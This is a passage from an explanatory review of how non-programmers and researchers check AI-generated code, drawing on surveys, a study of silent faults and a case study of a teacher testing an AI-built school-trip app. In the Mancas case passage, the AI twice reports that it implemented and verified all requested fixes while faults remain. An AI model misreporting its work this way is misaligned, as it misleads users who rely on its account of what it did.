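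Between the rounds, participants saw the results for their first three programs, but nobody taught them any Python, so some of them probably had the knowledge to find more faults in the first round and didn't use it. This could have been inert knowledge, but automation bias or low effort would produce the same pattern. One participant became suspicious after failing a task that had seemed to go well. Another had put in less effort because the tasks seemed unimportant. People may also have learnt from the first round what kind of trick to expect.

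A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They repaired 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from six people, but it fits with the finding that people tend to become less vigilant when faults are rare.

Participants rated their confidence in the final program at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the cases they got right and 5.8 minutes on the others.

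### What people say they do

Most people who make software with AI seem to know that it can be wrong. In their 2026 survey, Fawzy and colleagues asked non-developers, novices and professionals to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each group's median answer.

| Statement, in short | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
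|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code can look right but behave wrongly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The code is often fragile | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| I usually run it once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Non-developers agreed more than professionals with both statements, and more than novices with the last one. They also checked code less often, which seemed to reflect how much people coded without AI.

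Fawzy and colleagues suggest that awareness of the risks is widespread, while the ability to act on it depends on experience. But a person can know that AI-written code is often fragile without knowing which input will break it. A non-developer may lack that specific knowledge, in which case the problem is absent rather than inert knowledge. Prompting the AI again isn't necessarily a worse response, since a precise complaint may be the best thing a non-programmer can do.

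*Vibe Coding in Practice*, an earlier review by the same authors, collected 132 accounts of checking from blogs, forums and articles. People skipped checks in 36% of the accounts, tested or edited the code in 29%, trusted it without checking in 18%, and left the checking to the AI in 10%. Only 2% were classed as running the code to see if it works, which seems to contradict the survey. The figure is probably so low because the review also counted people as skipping checks if they relied only on the program running. The review looked for accounts with little or no testing and left out experienced developers who checked their code carefully, so its percentages can't show how common careless checking is.

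Running the code is also the usual check among scientists. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 researchers' accounts of a task for which they had used AI. The researchers had a median of six years' programming experience, so the findings aren't evidence about non-programmers, but most of the researchers could be expected to know their own field. They mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts and inspecting its output in 22.5%. Only 2.8% mentioned unit tests, which check small parts of a program against known answers, or similar automatic tests. The percentages cover only what people chose to mention, so the true figures may be higher.

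Some of these researchers chose tests that could expose faults, without using any special tools. One made two small data files for which the right answer was easy to work out and ran the program on them. A shop owner could do the same with three invented sales. Others accepted charts because they looked right, and one described a chart as "literally visually validated". Looking at a chart is a good way to check its colours and labels, but it may not reveal that the program dropped 50 of the 1,000 rows of data, because the chart could look almost the same.

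O'Brien and colleagues cite one study in which judging data by eye worked and another in which it made people overconfident in wrong results. They describe an old pattern among end-user programmers (people who program for their own purposes, as many spreadsheet users do), who tend to adjust code they don't fully understand until the output looks right. The spreadsheet research mentioned earlier fits this pattern, since people were more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. People can spot a weekly total of $20 million for a café at a glance, but not a total that is $40 too low.

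How people checked had little to do with their programming experience or with how confident they were in their checks. That confidence was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task. So people who program regularly may not choose better tests than people who don't, and may not know when their own tests are weak.

### A teacher tests her own app

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes in detail how a non-programmer tested an app. Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest, wanted an app to manage school trips. She had no background in software development but was a skilled user of database applications. She wrote most of a long specification in Romanian. Google's AI built the app in about seven minutes, but testing it took more than 24 hours of work.

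Her co-author, Christian Mancas, a database specialist, added four technical requirements to the specification, built a second app for comparison, and checked the database's design. She tested how the app behaved. Together they found many faults, some of which could be found with only knowledge of the task and an unusual test. The app's calendar stopped users from choosing a birth date before 2013, as the specification required, but users could get round this by typing the date. If they corrected a birth date, the pupil's age didn't change. The app also let them move a trip to the year 1.

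In this case, someone who can't program found faults that the AI missed, but she had plenty of time and an expert nearby, so it is unclear how many she would have found alone. The app stores children's names and dates of birth online, yet neither author tested whether an outsider could read those records.

Correcting the app took longer than building it. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes how the same pair sent the AI a long list of faults and requests. The AI reported that it had implemented and verified everything. When the pair tested the new version, users could still enter a birth date in the year 1 or in the future, reports lacked the subtotals they had asked for, and resizing a column sometimes crashed the app. After another round of corrections, the AI again reported success, but the pair found a missing feature.

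Mancas and Mancas say that non-developers can end up with a bug-free app this way. Testing can't establish that an app is bug-free, because the tests may miss some faults. The case also had two unusually persistent authors, one of them an expert. The 2025 review by Fawzy and colleagues describes other non-developers who got stuck on bugs they couldn't diagnose. We can't estimate from case reports how often non-programmers succeed, because people who give up may be less likely to publish an account, and people who never notice a fault have nothing to report.

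### Can knowledge of tests be absent or inert?

Choosing a test that reveals a fault requires knowledge that the reviewer may lack, or may have but fail to use (inert knowledge). This knowledge can come from the reviewer's own work or from experience with software, and non-programmers usually have much more knowledge from their work.

| Revealing test | What the reviewer has to know | If a non-programmer doesn't try it |
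|---|---|---|
| A charge followed by an equal refund | A refund cancels a charge | Probably inert knowledge |
| An order of exactly $20 | Programs often go wrong at a limit | Often absent knowledge |
| Typing a date instead of picking it | A program may check only one way of entering data | Could be either |
| Opening a client list without logging in | A login page may not protect the other pages | Often absent knowledge |

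These are guesses about a typical person. A café owner who has argued with a customer over whether $20 counts as "$20 or more" might think of the second test without knowing anything about programs. The last column also applies only if the person is trying to find faults.

A hint can help to distinguish inert from absent knowledge here too, but it can easily reveal what to test. Asking a shop owner "Have you tried a refund?" does this, whereas "What kinds of payment go through your till?" leaves the owner to think of refunds and see why they matter. Researchers could also ask people to describe their work in detail some weeks before or after they check a program. If an owner mentions refunds in the description but never tests one, despite a good reason to look for faults, the knowledge is probably inert. If the owner can't say what the total should be after a refund, the problem is an unclear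 specification instead.

*Looks Fine to Me* provides some indirect evidence. Participants had the requirements in a written brief and knew that the compulsory test was incomplete, yet in half of the first-round cases they checked nothing relevant to the requirements. At least for the program that ignored refunds, the missing test required only the brief and simple arithmetic. Anyone who missed that fault probably failed to use what they knew, though perhaps because they trusted the agent or didn't try very hard.

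Non-programmers could learn some of the missing knowledge, such as "try the exact limit" and "close it and open it again", without learning to code. But people can learn such rules and still fail to use them, and Wescourt and Hemphill's text on debugging strategies didn't help beginners to solve more problems. A checklist beside the program might work better than a lesson, because the reviewer wouldn't have to remember the rule, only to work out the limit in that program.
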